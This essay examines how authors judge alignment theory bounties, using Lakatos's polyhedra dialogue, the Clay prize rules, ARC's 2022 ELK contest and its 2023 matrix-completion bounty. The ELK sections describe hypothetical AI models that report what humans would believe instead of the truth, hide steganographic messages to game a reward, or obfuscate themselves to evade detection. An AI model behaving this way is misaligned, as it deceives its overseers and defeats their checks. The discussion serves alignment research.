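# Judging, partial credit and changing problem statements in alignment theory bounties

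## What a theory bounty promises and what its author must judge

A bounty is a public offer of money for an answer to a stated problem. The best-known examples are in mathematics, where the Clay Mathematics Institute holds $1 million for each of seven famous problems (*Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, 2022). AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of its researchers offer bounties of a few hundred dollars to $50,000, usually for unresolved questions in their own theoretical work.

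Whoever poses such a problem usually also decides whether an answer earns the money, and so becomes an author-judge, because hardly anyone else knows what the answer is for. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, offered a bounty on completing matrices. Its announcement, *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, posed two questions that a computer scientist could attack without knowing anything about AI. When ARC explained how the questions fitted into its research, in *Matrix completion prize results*, it warned that the explanation would probably mean little to readers without a lot of context on its work. An outside referee could have checked an algorithm, but only ARC could tell whether it was useful for that research.

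### Four decisions

When an answer arrives, the bounty's author must judge whether the argument is correct, whether it answers the statement as written, whether it answers the question the author had in mind, and who should be paid how much. People tend to use "solved" for all four, even though they require different knowledge. Any competent specialist can check the argument, and a careful reader can compare it with the wording of the offer. It is harder for an outsider to know what the author intended, especially if the author had not fully worked it out before posting.

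The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules cover these matters in separate clauses. A solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass after publication. It must completely solve the problem as officially described, so a paper on closely related questions does not count. It must also have "satisfactorily answered the questions raised" by that description. The institute may then divide the prize, and may include someone whose earlier published insight was crucial to the solution. The rules leave the decision at nearly every step to the institute's "sole discretion".

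A recent case shows that a proof can solve a problem as written and still leave open a question that some readers wanted answered. One of the seven problems concerns whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a fluid initially at rest can reach unbounded speed in finite time when a smooth external force pushes it throughout. The proof was published with a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer verify each step. The official description offers alternatives labelled A to D, and the proof establishes C and D, which allow such a force. It is therefore a correct answer to the written problem, but it does not show whether a smooth flow can break down without an external force. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute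 described the problem as "apparently" settled and left evaluation and credit to its prize rules, which suggests that it will keep to the problem as written. By late November 2026 it had awarded no prize for the result, and OpenAI does not intend to claim one.

### The hollow cube

A loophole answer meets the written statement but misses what the author wanted to know. Loose definitions make such answers more likely, as happened in a dispute about solids that ran through much of the nineteenth century. *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, by the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), retells the dispute as a conversation between a teacher and pupils in an imaginary classroom.

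The class has noticed that V − E + F seems to equal 2 for solids with flat faces, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube, for example, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The conjecture is that this holds for all polyhedra, and the teacher offers a proof that goes back to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. The teacher imagines that the surface of the solid is thin rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on the blackboard. With one face gone, V − E + F should now be 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change. Finally, the teacher removes the triangles one at a time, in an order that keeps the total the same, until a single triangle remains, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

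A pupil then produces a cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside it. Each of the two cubes contributes 2, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. This is a counterexample, a specific case in which a general claim fails. The mathematician Simon Lhuilier got the idea for it around 1812 from a friend's mineral collection, in which some crystals had other crystals visible inside them.

Suppose someone had offered a bounty for proving or refuting the formula for "all polyhedra" without defining the word. The arithmetic for the hollow cube is right, so if a polyhedron is any solid with polygonal faces, the cube refutes the formula as written. An author who wanted a law for every solid has the answer and should pay, but an author who meant only solids with a single closed surface will feel cheated and may be sincere about it.

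Lakatos has the pupils try out the possible reactions. One wants to drop the conjecture as false. Another, Delta, excludes the hollow cube as a "monster", because Delta says a polyhedron is really a surface and the hollow cube has two. The others respond with two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which form one connected surface but give V − E + F = 3. Delta tightens the definition, and a pupil called Alpha asks, as a taunt, why Delta doesn't just define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. That would make the claim irrefutable but empty. When Alpha later brings a picture frame, which gives 0, Delta still adds another condition, this time about the cross-sections of genuine polyhedra.

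Restricting the claim is more honest. In the continuation, *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, the pupil Beta accepts the odd solids as real exceptions and claims that the formula holds for all polyhedra except those with cavities or tunnels. Reminded of the joined tetrahedra, Beta adds "multiple structure" to the list of exceptions. The teacher points out that nothing guarantees the list is complete, so Beta makes the safer claim that the formula holds for convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes. That may exclude too much, since an L-shaped block is not convex but still satisfies the formula (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

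The remaining option is to go back to the proof and find the step that failed. *An Examination of Counterexamples*, in its outline of Lakatos's method, describes this as the search for the "guilty lemma", an intermediate claim that the proof relied on and that may have stayed hidden until then. For the hollow cube, the guilty lemma is that the surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. Removing a face from either the inner or the outer cube leaves the other closed, so the surface will not lie flat. We can make this assumption a condition of the claim, so that the formula holds for every polyhedron whose surface can be stretched flat after removing a face. This condition rules out the hollow cube. It also rules out the picture frame, which played no part in finding the condition, and it keeps the L-shaped block that Beta threw away. In a passage that *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*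 (2009) reproduces, Lakatos describes the concept that comes out of the proof as the main novelty of the improved conjecture, and adds that old counterexamples become examples in new fields of inquiry.

Even this version needs more work. If a small cube is glued to the middle of one face of a large one, the surface can still be stretched flat after a face is removed, but the total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The problem comes from the ring-shaped face around the small cube. A line drawn from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge does not cut the ring in two, so it adds an edge without adding a face. Before anyone mentioned a counterexample, one of the pupils had already doubted that each new line adds a face.

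### Restatements, drift and partial payment

A restatement is a change to the wording or target of a problem after its author has posted it. Delta's redefinitions and the stretching condition are both restatements that exclude the hollow cube, so knowing only that the wording changed tells an entrant very little. The source of the new wording and the other cases it settles matter more. The stretching condition comes from a step that failed, and it decides cases that nobody had raised, so a restatement of this kind teaches something about the problem. Restatements like Delta's only protect the claim, because they are made to keep the formula and each lasts only until the next counterexample appears.

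When a counterexample defeats one step of the proof, Lakatos has the teacher admit to changing position rather than rescue the step with a sentence beginning "I meant". An author who judges a bounty faces the same temptation, with prize money at stake. "That isn't what I meant" may be true, but the entrant has still done the work of showing that the statement did not capture what the author meant.

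The Clay Mathematics Institute has a rule for counterexamples to five of its seven problems. For the other two, Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, an answer in either direction goes through the standard procedure. If a counterexample effectively resolves one of the five, its finder can receive the prize. If the problem survives "after reformulation or elimination of some special case", the finder may get a small award from other funds, so that the million dollars stays available. The rule seems sensible, but the outcome depends on the institute's opinion of what survived.

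Problem drift is the difference that builds up, through repeated restatements, between the problem first posted and the one the author ends up judging or caring about. After five or six definitions, Delta's class is no longer discussing the solids it began with, although the formula on the blackboard has not changed. Drift doesn't require bad faith. A researcher who posts a problem halfway through a project will keep thinking about it, and may want something different by the time the answers come in.

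Bounty authors know this, at least roughly, and leave themselves room to judge. They can include a discretion clause, which leaves a decision to their judgement, or offer partial credit, which is money for work that helps but does not meet the stated condition for the full prize. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules of a 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI model to report honestly what it knows), the Alignment Research Center kept awards at its own discretion and told entrants that the rules were not fully precise. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, used both devices in *$500 Bounty Problem*, their 2025 bounty on natural latents. They wanted a proof, but said they might pay some fraction of the money for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it killed hope for any similar conjecture.

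Discretion lets an author reject an answer that exploits a loophole and reward a good idea that technically fails. The disadvantage falls mostly on entrants, who have to guess how a stranger will judge an answer they have not yet found.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the file, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. This removes most of the work of judging correctness, but it does not show that the formal statement means what the author intended, as the Lean reference manual explains. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this gap "specification risk" and leave responsibility for it with the human. For example, if a file defines a polyhedron as anything that satisfies V − E + F = 2, Lean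 will accept a very short proof that all polyhedra satisfy it. The practical remedy is to fix the formal statement in advance. In a December 2025 discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of conversations among Lean users, one participant argued for challenge files, which would give everyone a clear target for a proof. Posting such a file settles what the written statement is, but not whether it was the right statement to post.

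### Entropy and mutual information

The natural latents bounty and a second one that Wentworth and Lorell offered in 2025 on maximal shared information are both about how much information, measured in bits, one variable contains about another.

The entropy of a variable A, written H(A), is the average uncertainty about its value. The formula is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where the sum runs over the possible values a and p(a) is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after seeing B. If it is zero, the value of B determines the value of A.

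Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is the number of extra bits you learn about A from B when you already know C. It equals H(A|C) − H(A|B,C). It stays the same if you swap A and B, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C.

For example, a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. (A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* used this set-up, with an adjustable bias, as the simplest test case.) Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it twice. A and B are the two tosses, and C is which coin was drawn.

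Before any toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so H(A) = 1 bit. The two tosses agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so seeing B lowers the uncertainty about A by about 0.32 bits, to H(A|B) ≈ 0.68 bits. For someone who knows the coin, the uncertainty about A is 0.47 bits, and seeing B does not reduce it. So I(A;B|C) = 0, and the coin accounts for everything the two tosses have in common. The coin is a latent here, a variable that is not observed directly but explains the observed ones.

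Once B is known, the information A adds about the coin is I(A;C|B) = H(A|B) − H(A|B,C) ≈ 0.68 − 0.47 = 0.21 bits, so another toss still helps to identify the coin. If A and B were each a thousand tosses, the figure would be practically zero, since either batch alone would be enough to identify the coin.

Adding unrelated noise to a latent raises its entropy given A but doesn't change the mutual information between A and the latent given B. If C is paired with D, the result of an unrelated fair toss, the entropy given A rises by one bit, from about 0.47 to 1.47, because A carries no information about D. For the same reason, the mutual information stays at 0.21 bits. In the post *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*, one variable counts as approximately determined by another when its conditional entropy is close to zero. By that standard, a thousand tosses of the coin determine C, but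 no number of them determines the pair.

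## The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) ran in January and February 2022. A model trained to answer questions may learn to report what a person would believe instead of using its own latent knowledge, and ARC offered prizes for training methods that would prevent this. Entrants had to propose a method that survived every objection ARC had published so far, and ARC could publish more objections while the contest was running. They did not have to solve the problem, which ARC could not solve either.

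### Two ways to answer a question about a diamond

ARC's usual example is a diamond in a vault. In Holden Karnofsky's version in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, an AI operates traps and other controls to stop a robber, and people want it to say truthfully whether the robber took the diamond. They can watch the vault on camera, but the robber or the AI may tamper with the cameras.

One part of the AI, the predictor, takes video of the vault and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show next. To do this well, it has to keep track of more than the picture. If a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, the predictor may need to represent the screen to predict the next frames correctly, even when the video looks normal to a person. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still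 on its pedestal. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Both answer yes if the diamond is plainly there and no if the robber carries it off in full view. They differ only when the video misleads people, for example because the screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The direct translator then answers no and the human simulator answers yes. People can't fix this by adding such cases to the training data, because they would label them wrongly.

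The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case. A counterexample was a description of a way the world and the models could be that would make a proposed method produce the human simulator instead. It did not have to be likely. ARC listed nine features that such a case could have. The predictor's model of the world might differ so much from ours that translating it takes arbitrarily more computation than simulating a person. The predictor might also compute what a person will believe before it computes what is true, and after some kinds of tampering no further test might reveal that anything was wrong. Simply favouring the simplest or fastest reporter would fail in a world like that, because that reporter would be the human simulator.

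### A bar that could rise during the contest

ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that handled all the counterexamples described so far, so that ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC could award amounts in between for promising ideas it already knew, new counterexamples and work that clarified the problem. It said it mainly wanted to support people who were learning the problem well enough to contribute.

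ARC gave four people $11,000 in retroactive prizes for earlier proposals (David Dalrymple received $5,000, Ramana Kumar $3,000, John Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000), and had added the relevant counterexamples to the list by the time the contest opened. It could also add more during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could describe the idea and a counterexample in a public comment, and every later entry would have to survive that counterexample too. A proposal good enough for $5,000 in early January might therefore earn nothing in February.

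This restated the winning condition, but ARC had announced the procedure in advance and based the new requirements on how actual proposals had failed. In that respect, the requirements were closer to the stretching condition in Lakatos's classroom than to Delta's redefinitions.

The uncertain deadline disadvantaged people who worked slowly or had other commitments. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first planned to accept entries until the end of January, but warned that it might close the contest earlier or later depending on how many arrived. One reader commented on the announcement that the chance of an early close made them significantly more hesitant to try. ARC eventually accepted entries until the middle of February.

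ARC reduced the risk in another way, by offering to look at rough outlines and reply with something between "this qualifies" and "this definitely doesn't qualify". One participant sent in two short ideas and learned that existing counterexamples were meant to cover them. The first idea was to reward the AI for thinking in concepts that people share. Another participant explained that the most accurate predictor might be one that nobody can understand, so a developer who insisted on shared concepts could lose out to a competitor who did not. This second participant added that the idea might still work in practice, but ARC wasn't looking for a solution of that form.

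Some of the listed counterexamples were open to dispute. One of the retroactive winners tried to rebut ARC's objections to the winning idea, which was to ask the AI what many sensors would show if someone installed them. ARC had imagined tiny machines that replace everything in the room with fakes and reproduce the result of almost any experiment. The winner answered that some sufficiently small sensor would detect the machines before they were all active. ARC had already stated that the proposer had to prove a scenario impossible, which is hard to do when the scenario involves technology that nobody has built.

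### Who received the money

ARC judged the entries in two batches. For the first, which closed on 14 January, it evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks received the largest sum, $20,000. ARC counted eight winners, but its list names only seven people. It may have counted Jacob Hilton twice, since he appears once alone and once with Holly Mandel.

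ARC received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it admitted that it had underestimated how much different people's proposals would converge.

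Karnofsky would have received $15,000 in the first round, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. He had described ARC as a two-person organisation in *AI alignment research links*, on the Cold Takes blog, so the judges were close to their board. ARC still published the amount, and later listed him beside two of the winning families of ideas. Karnofsky estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He did not think he had found a solution worth getting excited about, but he now understood ELK well enough to nitpick it, and ARC had said it was paying for roughly that kind of understanding. Hilton went further into the subject and is now ARC's vice-president of research.

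In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple wrote that he would have been about half as likely to come up with his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He had therefore suggested that ARC give Viteri 25% of his own retroactive prize, or $1,250, and he believed that ARC had done so.

The figure comes from the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain. Each contributor's share is the amount they add on arrival, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If both contributions together are worth 1, Dalrymple's alone is worth 1/2, and Viteri's comment alone is worth 0, because someone still had to have the idea. Viteri adds 0 if he arrives first and 1/2 if he arrives second, so his average is 1/4. Dalrymple adds either 1/2 or 1, which averages 3/4. The calculation depends on the guess of "half as likely", but it is a more explicit account of credit than ARC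 gave for any of its own awards. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

### What counted as a new counterexample

As far as ARC knew, every entry failed in the worst case, so the judges had to decide how hard each one was to break. The rules required an entry to survive the listed counterexamples, which they explained as meaning that ARC "would need to specify something new about the test case" to break it. These conditions differ, because an objection can be missing from the list without requiring any new detail about the test case.

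Entries that failed to a listed counterexample were the easiest to judge. One group of entrants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while a direct translator's answers vary with what really happened. They proposed rewarding reporters for varied answers. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers by treating the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and using them to pick one of the worlds that fit the video. Its answers then have no connection with what happened to the diamond. This counterexample was already on the list, so ARC gave the best proposals of this type an honourable mention.

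The most popular winning strategy tried to reward *useful* variety. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter would earn a reward if the answers helped. The basic version fails because of steganography, the hiding of one message inside another. The reporter could agree with the second AI that different phrasings of "yes" mean different things. When people can't check an answer, it could also give whichever answer carries the most information. ARC did not say that this objection was on its list. It reasoned that the objection assumed nothing further about the world, since such channels are practically always available. It paid $1,000 for proposals that failed this way.

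The explanation about the test case supports ARC's decision under the published rule, and so does a warning in the rules that ARC would look for cases where a model games whatever score it is trained on. Hidden messages are an obvious way to game a reward for being informative. Still, it would be easy to read "all of the counterexamples that we've described so far" as a promise of $5,000 to anyone who got past the list.

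Improved versions of the strategy tried to close these channels. Some restricted the reporter to questions with only a few possible answers, or removed everything from its answers except their meaning. Others required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately. To defeat them, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its message in its choice of which consistent world to describe. For instance, it might encode the message in claims about the dark side of the moon, which hardly constrain the answers to other questions. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this efficiently in general. It imagined cases where the reporter could, counted that as a substantive extra pessimistic assumption, and awarded prizes.

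Other prizes followed the same reasoning. Marks, the only winner listed for his strategy, proposed penalising reporters whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose the robber raises the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two camera frames. Events in the vault change very little between attempts, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". It is difficult, however, to measure how small a change is. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the stored state but represents an enormous change in the world. The direct translator's answers would then be the ones that jump.

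ARC was less certain of its objection to another winning strategy. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an anonymous entrant called P., proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it could still answer questions about the world but no longer revealed what a person would see. ARC replied that the best compression might start from a simulated human's guesses about the world. It did not know whether any computer could do this in a reasonable time, since the most direct method would have to go through every possible world. This uncertainty helped the entrants' case for a prize, because it showed how much ARC had to assume.

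The hardest judgement was whether a counterexample was new or a variant of an old one. ARC's original report on ELK had considered penalising reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's reasoning, where it computes what the camera will show. That fails if the predictor can compute what a person will believe before it computes what is true. Several entrants proposed penalising reporters for relying on too many parts of the predictor instead. That fails if computing what a person will believe takes fewer parts than computing what is true. ARC remarked that these were not technically the same counterexample but had "identical structure", so it was a little ambiguous whether such proposals deserved a prize. Most of them had other components that required a more complicated counterexample, so ARC seldom had to decide.

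I think the remark shows the weak point in the rule, which is that a judge has to choose a level of detail before calling two counterexamples the same. Nearly every objection in the contest was the same in broad terms, that imitating a person might be easier than telling the truth, but a judge who described the objections narrowly enough would find a new one for every entry.

ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest. It said it had "no doubt" made plenty of mistakes, which it did not plan to correct because it lacked the time. It also warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently indicate that a proposal had little value.

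### The dispute over P.'s fifth proposal

P. won a prize for one entry and an honourable mention for another, P.'s fifth proposal. In the comments under the results, P. objected that nobody had produced a counterexample to it. P. assumed that ARC had grouped it with the strategies that a randomising reporter defeats.

P. proposed training a generator that takes a question and its answer and produces the predictor's state, the reverse of the usual method of training a model to read the state and produce an answer. To answer a new question Q when the predictor is in state z, you try each possible answer A and choose the one with the largest value of P(A|Q) × P(z|Q,A). The first factor is how plausible the answer is in advance, and the second is how likely the generator would be to produce the actual state from that question and answer. By Bayes' rule, this picks the most probable answer given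 the question and state. P. expected a generator under pressure to stay simple to map the word "diamond" directly to the predictor's representation of a diamond. The dishonest alternative would have to identify all the situations in which a person would *say* "diamond", which seemed like extra work.

Paul Christiano, replying for ARC, first said that the judges had grouped the proposal with strategies that help a second AI. P. did not see how hidden messages could defeat it, because the generator had to match the true distribution of the predictor's states, and encoding a message would only worsen its score. After rereading the submission, Christiano conceded that he had misremembered it and might have misunderstood it. He restated it as he now understood it and objected that the generator could imagine the scene as a person would and fill in the rest of the state at random. P. replied with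 a more precise version, in which random filling would score terribly.

They discussed what kind of generator P. meant until Christiano realized that he had been reading P.'s second submission throughout and hadn't noticed that the fifth was very similar. He agreed that the version P. had in mind seemed more promising, at least for the moment, than those that hidden messages defeat. He then sketched a new counterexample. The generator might build up the state in stages, at first treating the human's answer as evidence about the diamond. Once the state contained successful tampering, the generator could infer that the human had been fooled and stop using the answer as evidence.

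Christiano thought something like this would work, but said it was not yet a formal description and that the proposal was somewhat harder to break than the most similar one on the list. P. answered that the generator would gain nothing by behaving this way, since the humans in the training data were always right, but later withdrew that comment. The exchange ended without a worked-out counterexample or a change to the award.

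The proposal had met the condition for $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample, but the honourable mention was about right if the sketch was only a variation on the listed one. Disputes over informal counterexamples are hard to settle, and the two people best placed to settle this one had spent much of the discussion referring to different documents. The money at stake was probably small, because under the rules people who submitted several proposals were guaranteed only what their best one would have earned, and P. had already received $10,000 in the first round. The episode is more worrying for entrants who had no other prize and did not write in to complain.

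### The objection to worst cases

Mark Xu of ARC wrote under the results that, after about nine months of work, he thought ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but he still put the chance of a complete worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. He did not expect ARC to relax the problem before it found a counterexample showing a fundamental reason why the original version was impossible.

A commenter called this a mistake that locks out the most promising directions. The commenter argued that the training data always fit more than one model, so a solution has to rely on some structure that real models have, and a method that must work for every conceivable model can't rely on any. ARC did not answer this comment directly, but it accepts part of the criticism in its general description of its method. It acknowledges that working on worst cases may completely miss strategies that exploit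 important structure in realistic models. In return, ARC can consider many ideas quickly.

Some entrants proposed detecting a human simulator by checking whether another model could easily adapt it to predict human behaviour. ARC objected that the simulator might be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could reuse its parts. A commenter pointed out that strong obfuscation takes enormous computing resources. In one 2017 test, obfuscating a function that checks whether 32 bits are all 1 took over 23 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes. The reply was that obfuscation multiplies the resources needed only by a constant factor, while the gap between simulating a person and translating honestly can be as large as ARC likes. The commenter accepted that this was enough for the contest, but still expected the detector to work in practice.

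Both were probably right, because they were answering different questions. A worst-case standard suited a contest that two people had to judge, since they could reject a proposal by describing a possible world where it would fail, without running an experiment. But a rejection under that standard is weak evidence about whether the idea would help with a real AI system.

### Where ARC stands now

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published later in 2022, still aimed to distinguish a diamond that stays in the vault from one that only appears to, but took a new approach. ARC hoped to explain why the cameras show the diamond in cases where it is certainly safe, and to raise an alarm when they show it for a different reason. The difficulty is then deciding which reasons count as different. If a robber attacks with tiny robots of a kind nobody has seen before, and the AI's own robots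 fight them off, the diamond is safe for a very unusual reason. A former ARC researcher has doubted that any boundary could accept this case and still catch tampering.

By 2025 ARC had a narrower immediate goal. *Competing with sampling* (2025) described this goal as understanding a neural network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs, and called it more concrete than ARC's previous goals. ARC's later contests have moved in the same direction. Its bounty on completing matrices ended in 2023 with three partial prizes of $500. In 2026 it launched a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that entrants try to improve ARC's algorithms for estimating the outputs of random neural networks. A judge can compare an estimate with a measured value and does not have to decide whether an objection is new.

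ARC now works on a problem far removed from training an honest reporter, although it still intends to return to that one. Christiano came back as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. The current work concerns computations, where the thing to explain has an exact definition, and a second phase is meant to extend it to things that people can observe. When a commenter asked how this would capture what people mean, Christiano used the old diamond example, suggesting that one might define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what we observe. He wrote that he had some thoughts about why that should work, but that it was "far from a complete story".

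## The 2023 bounty on completing matrices

In May 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its next bounty, offering $5,000 for the answer to each of two questions about filling the gaps in a table of numbers. These answers would be much easier to check than a training method for honest AI. An entrant could win with a fast enough algorithm or a proof that no such algorithm exists. The proof could rely on any hardness assumption from the literature, which in principle included assumptions that might later turn out to be false.

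### Gaps in a table of covariances

The questions came from ARC's work on heuristic estimators, which are methods for making quick, revisable estimates of a quantity such as the variance of a neural network's output. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, describes the difficulty of making such estimates when some covariances are missing. Suppose three quantities X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of X and Y, which measures how far they vary together, is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z, but nobody has computed the covariance of X and Z. The matrix of covariances then has rows (1, 0.9, ?), (0.9, 1, 0.9) and (?, 0.9, 1).

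The variance of X − 2Y + Z is −1.2 plus twice the missing number, so setting that number to 0 would make the variance negative, which is impossible. Any value between 0.62 and 1 avoids the contradiction. The paper's preferred value is 0.81, the product of the two known covariances, which gives a variance of 0.42.

A symmetric matrix M is *positive semidefinite* (PSD) if vᵀMv is at least 0 for every vector v, or equivalently, if M has no negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that it leaves on the same line.) When M is a table of covariances, vᵀMv is the variance of the sum of the quantities weighted by the entries of v, so the condition means that no such variance is negative. A *completion* fills in all the missing entries. In the example, 0.81 gives a PSD completion and 0 does not.

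Question 1 gave m entries of an n × n matrix and asked for a way to tell whether a PSD completion exists. Question 2 gave a whole matrix A and a choice of m entries of AAᵀ, and asked for a PSD matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in those entries. In Question 2 a completion must exist, because AAᵀ is one, but computing all of AAᵀ takes too long.

Both questions have a time limit of roughly n times m steps. Computing each entry of AAᵀ takes about n steps, so the limit is about the time needed to compute m entries, and ARC wanted the completion to take little more. With n = 1,000 and m = 5,000, the limit is about 5 million steps, while multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the school method takes a billion.

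A table may have no completion even if each known part passes a separate check. Suppose four quantities, each with variance 1, are arranged in a ring. Three neighbouring pairs have a covariance of 0.9 and the fourth pair has −0.9. Each pair is possible by itself. We can picture the quantities as arrows of length 1, with each covariance as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of about 26°, so the first three pairs put the first and last arrows at most 78° apart. The fourth pair requires those two arrows to be about 154° apart, so no completion exists.

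Such rings are the main obstacle. The known entries can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each row and a line between two dots whenever their entry is known. If every ring of four or more dots has a line across it, the graph is called chordal, and by a theorem from 1984, checking the fully known blocks is enough to decide whether a completion exists. For other patterns, according to *A stronger Sylvester's criterion for positive semidefinite matrices* (2025), it "remains unclear" how to decide quickly. One commenter on the bounty suggested getting around this for Question 2 by computing extra entries of AAᵀ until the graph became chordal, but suspected that some patterns would need far too many extra entries and asked for a counterexample.

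### The missing diagonal

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first posted Question 1 on 3 May without saying that the known entries included the diagonal, which holds the variances. A commenter asked whether solvers could assume that they did. ARC said yes, because setting a missing diagonal entry to infinity in effect deletes its row and column.

Another commenter in the thread under the Alignment Research Center's announcement replied with the matrix whose rows are (?, 1) and (1, 0). Deleting the first row and column leaves a single 0, which is PSD. But no value of ? makes the original matrix PSD, because the product of its two eigenvalues is ? × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, so one is always negative.

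However, the rules allowed a solver to treat a matrix as PSD if all its eigenvalues were at least −ε, for a small constant ε. With ? = 1000, the eigenvalues are about 1000.001 and −0.001, so the matrix passes if ε is 0.001. For a smaller ε, a larger ? works. ARC's shortcut therefore gives the wrong answer about whether a PSD completion exists, but that answer is acceptable under the error allowed in the same announcement.

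ARC suggested dealing with zeros on the diagonal first. Jacob Hilton, a winner of the earlier contest, showed that this was not enough, using the matrix with rows (?, 1, 2), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1). It has no zero on the diagonal, but the known 2×2 block in the corner has an eigenvalue of zero, which causes the same problem. He thought that a large enough ? would again bring the matrix within the permitted error. ARC then changed the statement to make the whole diagonal known, which it said was cleaner and saved everyone from thinking about "weird corner cases".

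In Lakatos's classroom dialogue, Delta excluded the hollow cube because it was weird. Excluding awkward cases for that reason did little harm here, because the diagonal is available anyway in ARC's intended use. Computing all n variances on the diagonal takes about n² steps, which fits within the time limit as long as m is at least n.

The diagonal matters in Question 2 as well. A late commenter found an easy method that works if nobody asks for diagonal entries. For each requested entry, the method takes the 2 × 2 block of AAᵀ that contains the entry and the two variances, and places it in a matrix of zeros. It then adds up these matrices. Each one is PSD, so the sum is too, and every requested covariance is correct. But the variances can be far too large. For X, Y and Z, the two blocks overlap at Y and give it a variance of 2.

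ARC had said in the thread that an algorithm must work for entries picked by an adversary, who could ask for the diagonal. If ARC had let entrants choose which entries to match, this method would have been a good loophole answer. The commenter presented it as a solution to a restricted version of the problem and did not claim the prize.

### A demand inside the notation

ARC wrote the time limit as Õ(nm). The tilde means that the formula omits factors that grow only like a power of a logarithm, and ARC allowed such factors in n, the largest matrix entry and ε. Tightening ε from a thousandth to a millionth only doubles the logarithm of 1/ε, so an algorithm that met the limit would slow down by a modest factor, while one whose running time is proportional to 1/ε would take a thousand times as long. The announcement covered the requirement on ε in half a sentence near the end, and it proved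 to be the hardest part of the problem.

Jacob Stavrianos and Som Bagchi argued in the comments that logarithmic dependence would be difficult. They considered the related task of finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that is mostly zeros. One standard method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. Each multiplication takes little computation, since only the m nonzero entries matter, but the number of multiplications grows polynomially with the precision. The other method repeatedly squares the matrix. It needs very few rounds, but squaring fills in the zeros, so each round soon requires a full matrix multiplication, which exceeds the time limit.

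To connect this with Question 1, they noted that one natural completion to try has zeros in all the gaps. Checking it means finding its smallest eigenvalue, which is much the same task. They said this suggested the question was hard but didn't prove it, and the link is indeed loose. The table for X, Y and Z fails with 0 in the gap but can be completed with other values, so an algorithm might answer Question 1 without testing the zeros. Their argument also rules out only the two obvious methods, though it did identify the source of the difficulty.

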